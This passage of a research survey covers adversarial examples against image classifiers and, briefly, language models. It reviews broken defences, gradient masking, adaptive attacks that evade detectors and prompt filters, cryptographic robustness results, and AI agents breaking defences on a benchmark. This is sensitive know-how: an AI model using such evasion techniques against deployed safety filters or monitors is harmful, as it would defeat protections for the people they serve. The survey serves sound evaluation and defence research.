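| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
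| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

None of these papers reported a breakthrough in robust classification. The theorem doesn't disprove their claims, because a slow search at inference time might make classifiers that much more robust. Tramèr doubted it, partly because many of the detectors use simple statistical tests to reject inputs. Later attacks completely broke several of the detectors.

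One defence was reported to have high detection rates on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 8.9. That claim was impossible because the radius is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often just replace one digit with another.

Passing the audit does not make a detector safe either. The robustness claimed for the detector in the 8/255 row was lower than the best classifiers achieved at half the radius, so the claim was plausible, but Marro and Lombardi note that other researchers fooled the detector in the same year.

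Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while the detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector therefore did about as well at twice the classifier's radius. It was also efficient to run, so certified defences can in practice achieve most of the gain that the theorem allows.

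### Nine adaptive defences

Other inference-time defences give every input a label but process it first. Of the nine that Croce and colleagues tested, seven purify the image and two adjust the network's internal values. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without each defence, along with the time needed to classify an image compared with the underlying network alone:

| Defence | Inference time | Published | Re-measured | Network alone |
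|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Purification in a single learned step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Purification with a hand-crafted objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purification with a learned objective | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purification with added noise | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Correction of internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
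| Purification with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification using additional images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purification with a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The radius was 8/255, except for the correction of activations, which they tested at 2/255.

Four of the defences made the network less robust than it was without them. Some of these losses are small enough to be measurement error. The differential-equation layer, for instance, lowered robustness by 1.7 points, which is 17 of the 1,000 images Croce and colleagues used. One defence made no difference, and three added between 3.7 and 5.6 points to networks that had almost no robustness.

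The generative model is the exception, raising robust accuracy from zero to about 34%. That is well below the 46% of Mądry and colleagues, and classifying an image took 176 times as long. All the defences with a robust accuracy above 40% started from networks that were already robust.

The amount of computation had little to do with the result. The slowest defence took 518 times as long as the network alone and gained 3.7 points, while another took four times as long and gained 4.9. None of the nine defences used its extra time to check local robustness exactly, so their failure is not evidence against Counter-Attack's guarantee. It does show that a defence can avoid the hard training problem and still fail.

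Randomised smoothing, which also does extra computation on each input, has held up because a theorem supports its certificates, whereas the claims made for the nine defences were based only on measurements.

### Attackers with limited computing power

An exact version of Counter-Attack is safe within its radius even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers rarely require that much, since most encryption can be broken in principle, but only by a search that would take far too long. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* describes a classifier that is robust in this weaker sense, against attackers with limited computing power.

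The construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The construction starts with a classifier that makes few mistakes on ordinary inputs but has many adversarial examples, and attaches a signature to each input. The new classifier outputs the old classifier's label if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise.

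An attacker who alters the input now needs a valid signature for the altered version, which is infeasible to forge. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could try every possible signature. Signatures are short, so replacing one adds little to the size of the perturbation, which is the number of changed bits. If the old classifier was wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and attackers could fool it on 95%, the new one is wrong on about 5% against attackers with limited computing power and about 95% against attackers with unlimited power.

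This version requires the learner to know the public key in advance, which the usual definition of a learning problem doesn't allow. The construction therefore creates a new key pair for each input and attaches the public key as well. An attacker might then replace that key with one whose secret key they know. To prevent this, an error-correcting code spreads the public key over many bits, so replacing it would take far more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

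A second construction uses a classifier that always answers 0 or 1, with no option to reject an input. Attackers with feasible computing power almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computing power make it wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

A signature shows that nobody has altered the input since someone signed it, but it doesn't help a network recognise anything. A camera could sign its photographs, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera photographs it.

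The paper also proves that any scheme like this needs some computational hardness. Suppose a classifier is more robust against feasible attackers than against unlimited ones, and an efficient algorithm can generate the inputs. Then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm can find one. This is average-case hardness, so the NP-completeness of attack, which concerns only the worst case, would not be enough to protect a classifier.

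For some kinds of data, attackers gain little from unlimited computing power. A 2019 result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which the paper summarises, applies when an input's coordinates are independent and the attacker is limited in how many of them may change. It shows that a polynomial-time attack can then find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of the coordinates. The result doesn't cover photographs, because their pixels are not independent.

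### An attack or a defence

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss study what happens when the attacker or the defender has much more computing power than the other. They measure computing power by the number of logic gates in each side's circuit. The attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one, and the defender may flag inputs as well as label them.

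A transferable attack succeeds if, without seeing any model, it produces inputs that every defender below a given size often labels wrongly and can hardly tell from natural inputs. An adversarial defence publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps some of the rule's random bits private. It succeeds if, against every attacker below a given size, either the model labels the attacker's inputs mostly correctly or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural ones.

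Gluch and colleagues proved that at least one of the two exists for every classification task that circuits of size about √S can learn. The winning side has size about S and beats all opponents of size up to about √S. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a side with a trillion gates would beat every opponent with up to a million.

The proof sets up a game between all attackers and all defenders of size about √S. Each defender scores points for labelling the attacker's input correctly and for telling it apart from natural inputs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a definite value if both sides may choose their strategies at random. Each side also has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only about √S circuits. Since each circuit has size about √S, the whole mixture has size about S, which explains the quadratic gap.

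If the value is low, the mixture of attackers is a transferable attack, and if it is high, the mixture of defenders provides the flagging rule. The defender tosses a private coin to choose between two tests. One flags an input if the mixture of defenders flags it, and the other flags it if the mixture's label differs from the published model's. Each input in a classification task has only one correct label, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

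The guarantees improve on those of an earlier paper by Gluch and others, which also allowed a third outcome based on watermarks. Gluch and colleagues compare the two results at two settings (differences in flagging rates are in percentage points):

| Result | Attack: share of wrong labels | Attack: difference in flagging rates | Defence: share of wrong labels | Defence: difference in flagging rates |
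|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, setting 1 | at least 21% | below 58 | below 92% | at least 0.05 |
| New, setting 1 | at least 21% | below 2 | below 54% | at least 0.1 |
| Earlier, setting 2 | at least 10% | below 80 | below 44% | at least 0.0005 |
| New, setting 2 | at least 10% | below 1 | below 25% | at least 0.005 |

An attack must meet both of its conditions, but a defence needs to meet only one of its two against each attacker. The new guarantees are meaningful for the attack, whose inputs cause many errors and look almost natural, but weak for the defence. In the first setting, a defence can be wrong on up to 54% of the attacker's inputs, which can be worse than a coin toss because the tasks have two possible labels. In the second setting the limit is 25%, but the defence can instead qualify through a difference of 0.005 percentage points in flagging rates. If the rule flags about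 half of all inputs, it would take roughly 100 million inputs to detect that difference. A defence could therefore meet the definition and still let through most of an attacker's inputs.

Gluch and colleagues give an example of each outcome. In the attack example, each input consists of a public key, a plain bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The two bits agree in natural inputs, so a learner can read the plain one. An attacker submits inputs in which the bits are independent, and no feasible defender can distinguish these from natural inputs. In the defence example, the task is to decide whether a number is above an unknown threshold. The defender keeps the training examples and flags any number that falls in the gap between the largest example below the threshold and the smallest one above it. This works however much computing power the attacker has, because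 the defender can make mistakes only in the gap.

Nobody knows which outcome holds for photographs. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to perturbation balls, because its attacker may submit anything.

### A task where inference-time work helps

For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues proved that work at inference time can achieve something no fixed model can. Their example uses a long computation that nobody can speed up by running steps in parallel. Each question contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps (ℓ is called the level) and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer contains a state at least √ℓ steps further on, also with a proof.

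Suppose the defender can run about a million steps during training. The published model can store states up to about that level, which is far more than natural questions require. The attacker starts at level 1 and repeatedly gives the model's answer back to it as the next question. Each valid answer moves the computation forward, and about 2,000 in a row would take it past level one million, so the model must fail somewhere along the way. The attacker submits the question on which it fails.

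Half the natural questions are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts its question too, so the defender can't see that the question's level is unusual. The attacker can still check the model's answers during the search because some natural examples come with decryption keys.

A defender who can work on the question after it arrives has no such difficulty. The attacker doesn't have enough compute to produce questions far beyond level one million, and the defender needs only about 1,000 further steps to answer one at that level. If the question is encrypted, the defender carries out these steps on the encrypted data without learning the level. A defender with about S training compute therefore needs only about √S more work per question to withstand attackers of size about S. No fixed model that has the same training compute and is quick to run withstands even much smaller attackers.

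The task has no transferable attack either, because the inference-time defender would withstand one. So the dichotomy between attack and defence does not hold for generative tasks when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. These results depend on several strong cryptographic assumptions.

The result is unlikely to help defend image classifiers, because Gluch and colleagues show that no such advantage exists for classification tasks. A published flagging rule can repeat the extra computation and flag any input on which its label differs from the model's. The inference-time computation in their example also does not use the trained model, whereas a language model that reasons for longer is still the same model.

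### Measurements on reasoning models

Gluch and colleagues nevertheless see the theorem as formal support for experiments on language models that reason before they answer. According to their summary, Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that more computation at inference time made reasoning models more robust to many kinds of attack. There were exceptions when the attacker could get the model to reason less, distract its reasoning or exploit an ambiguity in its rules. Gluch and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that the gains depended on hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker, and that more reasoning could make a model less robust when the attacker saw it.

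Some defences use a separate filter to screen a model's prompts, but Ball and colleagues showed in 2025 that there can be adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that extra computation helped mainly when training had already made the model robust to the kind of input under attack. Counter-Attack has the same limitation for a simpler reason. Its check can accept an image only if the network is already robust at that image, however much computation the defender uses.

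## Evaluation errors behind the broken defences

Most of the broken defences were never robust. Their designers tested them with attacks that missed the adversarial examples, then took this as evidence that there were none. Later attacks found the missed examples with modest computation, and researchers could usually say exactly why the original tests had failed. This explanation doesn't depend on any hardness theorem.

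### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In a classifier that doesn't do this, the gradient shows which way to change the input. For example, a classifier might take a single number x, compute the score x − 0.45, and answer "B" if the score is at least zero and "A" otherwise. If the input is 0.43 and ε is 0.05, the attacker can reach any number from 0.38 to 0.48. The score has a slope of 1, so a gradient attack increases the input to 0.48 and changes the answer from A to B.

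Now suppose the defender rounds x to one decimal place before computing the score. Numbers from 0.35 up to 0.45 become 0.4, and numbers from 0.45 up to 0.55 become 0.5. Every number keeps its label, but the score is now a staircase:

| x | Score without rounding | Slope | Score with rounding | Slope | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | −0.02 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 | A |
| 0.46 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | B |

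A gradient attack on the second classifier that starts at 0.43 finds a slope of zero and doesn't move. An evaluator who relied on this attack would wrongly report that only the second classifier is robust at 0.43. The two classifiers label every number the same way, and 0.46 is an adversarial example for both.

Random guessing would soon expose the mistake here, because 30% of the attacker's range has the label B. Guessing rarely works on images, where the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when deciding which way to move, then check the result on the real classifier.

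The networks that Marro and Lombardi built from logical formulas also have flat steps, and finding an adversarial example for them is NP-complete. There is no known smooth function that an attacker could follow to find one, whereas in the rounding example the attacker can follow the obvious choice, x − 0.45. Gradient masking therefore blocks one type of attack without making the attacker's problem hard.

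Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of what they call obfuscated gradients, which are masked gradients that result from a defence's design:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the input or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next.
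- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a purifier that processes an image again and again. The slopes of the stages multiply, so 50 stages with a slope of 0.5 give a total of about 10⁻¹⁵, and 50 stages with a slope of 2 give about 10¹⁵.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed this to distillation shrinking the gradients used by the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. This shrinkage turned out to be gradient masking, though they saw it as a strength.

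A network's last layer gives each class a score, which a function called softmax converts into a probability. With two classes whose scores differ by s, the leading class gets the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). During distillation, the network divides its scores by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before applying softmax, so it learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual. After training, it applies softmax to these larger scores without dividing them.

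Suppose two scores differ by 3 after division by 100. The leading class then has a probability of 95% during training. After training, the scores are no longer divided, so the difference is 300 and the slope of the probability is about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the scaling removes no adversarial examples.

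In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this effect on MNIST. The absolute values of a network's scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. After they undid the scaling and made two other small changes, the attack's success rate against the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation gave no visible protection, although they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. Later that year, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they introduced three attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

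### Ten detectors

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who didn't know a detector was in use, attackers who knew only how its designers had trained it, and attackers with full access to it. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. The original tests had often used weak attacks, such as the one-step fast gradient sign method.

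Other detectors failed only when the attacker took them into account. On MNIST, two detectors based on neural networks caught at least 98% of adversarial examples from a strong attack that ignored them. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time. The average Euclidean size of their changes to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other.

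Another detector relied on the assumption that adversarial images produce unusual values inside the network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original on the detector's measure in 80% of cases.

Carlini and Wagner nearly overestimated one defence, a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network and flags an image if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack. They had chosen a loss that was difficult to optimise, and a different loss fooled the detector 98% of the time. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported a partial success in good faith. Even so, this was the only one of the ten defences that they didn't consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it made the changes needed for an attack five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

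Computational limits did contribute to one failure. The detector was based on a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy, which can in theory always tell a set of adversarial images from a set of natural ones. Computing the test exactly is infeasible, so the detector used a fast approximation, which found no difference on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. The experiment can't show whether the exact test would have worked against an adaptive attacker.

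### The ICLR defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues left out defences with proofs and one that claimed to be secure only if its weights stayed secret. Of the nine that remained, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. For four of these, the published and re-measured accuracies under attack were:

| Defence | Form of masking | Published | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of bits) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
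| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purifies images with a generative model) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Some of the original papers contained signs that their evaluations were flawed. The thermometer encoding paper reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training gave 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the network. But adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can do anything that a less informed attacker can, so the attack with full access must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone.

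The designers of random resizing considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their defence enlarges an image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Processing all of them for every step of an attack would be slow, and the designers inferred from this that the defence was secure. But an attacker only needs a good estimate of the average gradient, which a sample of combinations provides. Athalye and colleagues used this approach to reduce accuracy to zero.

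Athalye and colleagues also argued that making attacks slower does not make a defence more robust. The adversarial examples still exist even if an attack takes ten seconds to find them instead of one.

### Adaptive tests that were not good enough

Hardly any of the defences studied in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack in their original evaluation. The share rose to about a third in 2018, and to nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020. Their attacks still broke all thirteen, and most of the defences were no more robust than a baseline network. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defence. All but one team replied, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

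The researchers who broke these defences needed no new techniques and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". Many designers had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without tailoring it to their own. Others had used attacks that ignored part of the defence or ran for too few steps.

Another common mistake was to maximise a loss whose highest value doesn't correspond to a successful attack. For example, suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector. Each gives a number that is positive when it has been fooled, and the attack maximises their sum. An image that scores 10 on the classifier and −5 on the detector has a sum of 5, although the detector catches it. An image that scores 1 on each fools both, but its sum is only 2. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the first image would still have the higher sum.

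| Audit | Defences | Result | Main causes of the overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Defensive distillation | Broken | Very large scores that made the gradients useless |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors | All evaded | Weak attacks; attacks that ignored the detector; tests on MNIST only |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine from ICLR | Six broken completely, one partially | Obfuscated gradients |
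| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen from leading conferences | All broken | Adaptive attacks that left out parts of the defence, used an unsuitable loss or stopped too early |

None of these causes concerns the search for robust parameters. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so evaluation requires judgement about each new design.

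### Checklists and standard attacks

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
2. An attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.
4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
5. A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

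Each of these results makes sense only if the gradient attack is working badly. With no limit on the perturbation, for instance, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test anyway, although it can't show whether a defence owes its apparent robustness to masked gradients, a common problem with defences that inject random noise.

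*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist. Every item on it would have exposed a flaw in at least one evaluation that researchers later overturned. But the paper describes the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them blindly.

A standard set of attacks leaves less to the evaluator's judgement. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020, has no settings to tune. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, if one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7, robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone but 30% against the two together.

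*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 models and lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each. Readers will therefore now notice if the designers of an ordinary trained network choose a conveniently weak attack, but standard attacks can still make unusual defences look more robust than they are.

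### Tests that reveal a failing attack

If an attack finds no adversarial examples, either the network is robust or the attack is too weak. Two groups have developed checks that require less computation than exact verification, because they examine the attack instead of trying to prove that the network is robust.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, monitor an attack while it runs. Their software raises a warning if, for example, gradients are zero, nearby points have very different losses, or the loss is still improving when the attack stops. They then repair the attack and run it again. On 100 test images per defence, they measured these robust accuracies:

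| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | What the checks revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Numerical errors that destroyed the gradients |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest values in each layer) | 67% | 9% | Very noisy gradients; adversarial examples found but discarded |
| Ensemble of deliberately different networks | 48% | 0% | Only ten attack steps |
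| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | An attack that ignored the compression |
| Detector with an extra class for attacks | 75% | 3% | Too few steps; an attack that got stuck in the extra class |
| Adversarial training | 48% | no repair needed | No warnings |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 was enough to bring the ensemble from 48% to zero. The adversarial examples were discarded because of a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found that versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. In the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, this happened on 23% of the images.

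The table also shows that standard attacks are not always enough. k-Winners-Take-All had robust accuracies of 35% and 28% under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, but only 9% under the repaired attack.

Pintor and colleagues then applied their checks to six more recent robust models, most of them from RobustBench. All six triggered a warning because an attack with no limit on the perturbation failed on some of the ten images tested. They concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable, but they did not report lower robust accuracies for these models. The warnings are therefore a reason to test further, but they do not show that the published figures were far off.

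Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check an attack by planting an adversarial example for it to find. The procedure for one image is:

1. Pick random points well inside the perturbation ball and other points on its edge.
2. Keep the defence's network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to separate the inner points from the points on the edge.
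3. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the image at the centre.

The points on the edge now have a different label from the centre, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If an attack can't find one, its failure on the original defence should not give us confidence in that defence.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector, and the original attack had ignored its detection step.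 An adaptive attack reduced the detector's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the network's predicted label instead of moving away from the true one, so when the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because its modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find. Passing is necessary, but these cases show that it doesn't prove an attack is strong enough.

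### Whether overestimates have shrunk

Evaluation practice improved between 2017 and 2020, but large errors continued. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues broke two recent, previously unbroken defences. In the same year, Croce and colleagues re-measured nine inference-time defences. The median overestimate of robustness was about 13 percentage points, and the largest was more than 50.

The errors seem to depend on the type of defence. AutoAttack works well on ordinary networks with usable gradients, and adversarially trained networks have mostly kept their measured robustness. Purifiers, detectors and randomised defences need attacks designed for them, and the worst overestimates of robustness come from these defences.

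The evidence is thinner for image defences since 2024. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority* described the cycle of proposals and breaks as persistent, but that is a general judgement, not a new measurement. For language models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the non-random defences it tested had almost no robustness against a stronger attack. In its tests, the attack worked so poorly against randomised defences that only proofs could show how robust they were.

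### Breaking defences automatically

If software could break defences with little effort, designers could find most overestimates of robustness before publication. In March 2025 Carlini and colleagues used AutoAdvExBench to test how close AI agents were to doing this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, which are known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it can alter the images within the perturbation limit so that the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value.

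| Model | Research code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 of 51 (about 21%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 or 9 of 51 | 18 of 24 (75%) |

(The paper gives both counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code.) Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Carlini and colleagues also recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 research defences in the required form and computed gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of these and a multi-step attack on 11. The agent therefore failed on 29 of the 51 defences before it began searching for an adversarial example. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, largely because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

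According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Much of the work in breaking a defence is therefore ordinary software engineering, which has nothing to do with NP-completeness.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about the defences themselves. Carlini and colleagues simplified some of them and may have chosen poor settings, so they warn that a successful attack doesn't prove that the original defence is broken. A failed attempt may only mean that the agent couldn't get the code to run. The results describe models from early 2025, so they don't measure what agents can do now, but they do show that some attacks on research code cost only a few dollars.

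Attacks that are easier to run would help researchers discard defences that don't work. They would make the remaining defences more robust only by helping designers learn sooner which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Evaluation errors as a symptom

A supporter of the hardness explanation can accept all these diagnoses and still argue that hardness is the underlying cause. If real robustness is unattainable, nearly every striking result that researchers publish will be wrong, even if most researchers evaluate their work carefully.

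Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas for defences. They recognise every success, but they also mistake 5% of the failures for successes, and they publish only what looks like a success. The share of published successes that are false then depends heavily on how many ideas really work:

| Ideas that really work | True successes | False successes | Share of published successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
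| 200 | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 50 | 50 | about 48 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | about 50 | 98% |

The evaluators are equally careful in all three cases. In the bottom row, almost every published defence is eventually broken, and each break has a different, ordinary explanation, such as too few attack steps or a programming error.

Trial and error makes this worse. A designer who tries many variants against the same attack and keeps the one with the highest measured accuracy is selecting for anything that defeats that attack. If masking gradients is much easier than achieving real robustness, the selected variant will usually mask gradients, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

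The hardness of verifying robustness also contributes. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical theorem, because it asserts that no attack can succeed. Most defence papers support this claim only with a list of failed attacks, rather than a proof that readers can check line by line. Without a proof that is practical to compute, a false claim can survive until somebody designs an attack that succeeds.

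I think the selection argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that the underlying obstacle is computational.

It works equally well if true successes are rare because data is scarce, networks are too small or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether evaluation errors are a symptom or a separate problem:

- If real robustness is out of reach, better tests should make striking claims disappear without raising true robustness. If poor tests were holding researchers back, better ones should lead to real progress. On CIFAR-10, measured robust accuracy rose from 47% in 2018 to about 75% in 2024, mostly under standard attacks. This counts against the strongest form of the argument. But the gains came mainly from adversarial training with more data and larger networks, not from the new kinds of defence that kept failing.
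- If errors are a symptom, they should be less common among published results on tasks where robustness is achievable. Defensive distillation failed on MNIST, where adversarial training reached 89% two years later. The two results used different perturbation limits, so this is only a hint that false claims also occur on easier tasks.
- Selection predicts that modest claims will survive more often than striking ones. At ICLR 2018, the two defences whose claims held up had reported 46% and, at half the usual radius, only 16%. Two cases prove little, and both used adversarial training. A random sample of published defences would be a much better test than audits of defences that researchers picked by hand, and cheap automated attacks could make one affordable.

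Linking the errors specifically to computational hardness would also require ruling out a shortage of data. An experiment could use artificial images, with unlimited examples and a robust classifier known to the experimenters. If false claims remained common there and true successes rare, a lack of data could not be the reason.

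## Threat models, information and the order of play

A defender usually has to publish a model before anyone attacks it, and the attacker can then study it for weaknesses. This order would favour the attacker even if both sides had unlimited computing power and tested their work carefully. The threat model also defines the perturbation ball, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. A badly chosen ball can make a defence fail, or appear to succeed, for reasons that have little to do with computation.

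### Moving second

Suppose there are two defences and two attacks, and each attack beats one of the defences:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
| Defence 2 | Defender wins | Attacker wins |

The side that moves second always wins, because it sees the other side's choice and can pick the attack or defence that beats it. More computing power doesn't help the side that moves first, because both sides already know how every attack fares against every defence.

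The defender can do better by choosing at random after the attacker has committed to an input. In this table, choosing by coin toss stops each attack half the time. But on photographs, attackers have often found a single input that works against most of a defence's random choices, as Athalye and colleagues did.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to move first. An attack that ignores the defender's model draws its inputs from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. Several detectors did this successfully but failed when Carlini and Wagner adapted their attacks to each one, because the distribution was no longer fixed.

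Such a detector might be useful as a reactive defence, which its owner updates after each new attack. It is not a proactive defence, which must withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Gilmer and colleagues think the field might have avoided some of its cycle of claims and refutations if papers had stated which kind of defence they proposed.

### Six asymmetries

In his thesis, Marro lists six advantages that attackers have over defenders. The last column of this table, which is not in the thesis, gives the main source of each advantage:

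| Asymmetry | Attacker | Defender | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target information | Can study the finished defence | Has to guess what future attacks will look like | Order of play |
| Data | Needs no knowledge of the data distribution | Needs samples from it | Data |
| Objective | Only has to cause an error | Also has to keep the model accurate | Definition of the task |
| Input space | Starts from one given input | Has to protect every input | Data and computation |
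| Success condition | Needs one adversarial example | Has to rule out all of them | Computation |
| Constraint | Can often use any wrong label | Needs one particular label | Definition of the task |

The "for all" in the Σ₂ᴾ theorem comes from the success condition. With unlimited computing power, the defender could check every point in the ball. The defender would have to repeat this check for every training image, but the greater difficulty is that robustness on those images may not carry over to new ones.

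The other four advantages don't depend on computing power. For example, MagNet, a defence, learned from sample images what ordinary inputs look like, but attackers found adversarial examples that it accepted as ordinary. The complexity theorem therefore explains only a small part of Marro's list.

Marro derives four guidelines from the asymmetries. A defence should:

1. use no information from outside the model it protects;
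2. ignore the model's ordinary loss, or let the user choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness;
3. take the particular input into account at inference time;
4. solve a problem no stricter than the attacker's.

He checked 45 defences against these guidelines. None of them meets all four, and attackers had broken 37, five of them only partly. If the asymmetries explained these failures, defences that met more of the guidelines should have survived more often. They did not:

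| Guidelines clearly met | Defences | Broken, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| 1 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 2 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| 3 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

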